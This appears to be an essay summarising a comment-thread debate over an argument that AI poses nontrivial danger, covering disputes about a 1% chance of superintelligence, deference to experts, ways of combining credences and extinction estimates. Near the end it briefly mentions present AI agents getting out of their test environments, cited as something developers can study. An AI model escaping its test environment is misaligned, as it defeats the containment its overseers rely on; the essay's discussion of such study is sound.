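An argument with a modest conclusion can still rest on a contentious premise. *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* concludes only that AI might change the world in ways that are very bad for people. Its first premise is that AI will probably change life more, in a short time, than anything since our species began. Its second is that such rapid change is hard to steer, which few would deny. Many sceptics would reject the first premise, although they could accept the conclusion without it. *An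 argument for focusing on making AI go well* suggests combining claims that are almost certainly true with claims that have an uncomfortably high chance of being true, which is closer to what Chappell does.

### How critics answered

The commenter fergusq, an AI researcher, rejected the 1% in the first premise because he thought the chance of ASI in any given decade was far lower. He also thought current language models were not a step toward ASI, because they couldn't assess their own abilities and efficiently learn the ones they lacked. He compared the excitement to that of the 1840s, when people were discussing whether Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could embody intelligence, a hundred years before anyone built a general-purpose electronic computer.

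Chappell replied that a 1% chance is very different from a prediction. People in the 1840s could reasonably have given rapid progress a small chance and still been about 99% sure that it wouldn't happen. He thought it would be incredible to deny that the present would be among the 100 greatest periods of breakthroughs in computer science before ASI. If each of those periods were equally likely to lead to ASI, the chance for ours would be 1%. But this assumes that the breakthroughs are all on the way to ASI, which is what fergusq doubted.

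Another commenter, David Mathers, agreed with Chappell about the 1% but wrote that it is very hard to make further progress when one person finds it incredible to deny something and the other doesn't. He didn't think there would be more than 20 similar jumps before AGI, but when he asked himself what evidence he had for this, he found too little. In another discussion, about the stakes of preventing extinction, Chappell told a critic that he had little to add if the critic didn't share his "substantive judgment".

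Mathers then argued from disagreement, saying that since serious researchers think AGI may be near, fergusq should give some weight to the possibility that he is wrong. Fergusq called this an appeal to authority and wanted to assess the researchers' arguments instead. Mathers answered that people can also misjudge arguments, so anyone who wants accurate credences should allow for that.

Mathers is right about this, but how much other people's opinions should change a credence depends on the method of combining them. If fergusq's own credence is 0.1% and he gives 5% of the weight to people whose credence is 20%, the weighted average is 1.1%, just enough for Chappell's premise. The weighted geometric mean of the odds gives a credence of only 0.13%.

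They also disagreed about whose opinion should count. A third commenter, Yarrow Bouchard, said that non-experts should defer to climate scientists but not to people who believe in alien spacecraft, no matter how many there are or how long they have studied the subject. She thought AGI forecasts were more like the second case, because a forecast that gives an event a 2% chance of happening within a decade can't be shown false if the event doesn't happen. That is true of a single forecast, but people can check a forecaster's record over many questions. Mathers replied that AGI, unlike some of the beliefs she mentioned, doesn't conflict with known science, and that some of the field's leading researchers take it seriously. Fergusq added that AI companies have a strong financial incentive to say AGI is close, which is a good reason to discount their statements but not to ignore them.

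Later in 2026, general-purpose models solved famous problems in mathematics. This weakened the objection to the first premise, because it is now harder to be more than 99% sure that current methods are irrelevant to ASI. The objection remains, though, because solving such problems doesn't show that a model can keep learning new skills as it works, and fergusq considered that the most important missing ability.

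Fergusq also objected to the conclusion, arguing that companies, universities and governments already take AI risk seriously, and that nobody can study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist. The first point is relevant because Chappell calls for *further* investigation, and a risk that deserves a great deal of work could already be getting enough. The second is weaker, since developers can learn something about controlling future systems by studying how present AI agents get out of their test environments.

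Vasco Grilo disputed the size of the risk. He put the chance of human extinction over the next ten years at one in ten million and said he knew of no evidence-based quantitative model that suggested otherwise. Under the assumptions above, a precaution that reduced this risk by a tenth would save 80 lives on average, compared with about a million for the median sceptic, whose forecast covers the rest of the century. His figure doesn't include futures in which people survive but lose their power, so it doesn't address the third premise. It is also very confident for an estimate based partly on the absence of a model.

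Grilo nevertheless agreed that there should be some investigation and precautions. He objected only to calling more of them "urgent". Mathers, who took the risk much more seriously, wasn't sure whether effective altruists should give more money to AI safety, and gave his own to animal welfare. So the weaker conclusion attracted agreement from people with very different credences. But they agreed only that society should do something about AI risk. To decide how much, they would have to go back to estimating how large the risk is and how much the work reduces it.
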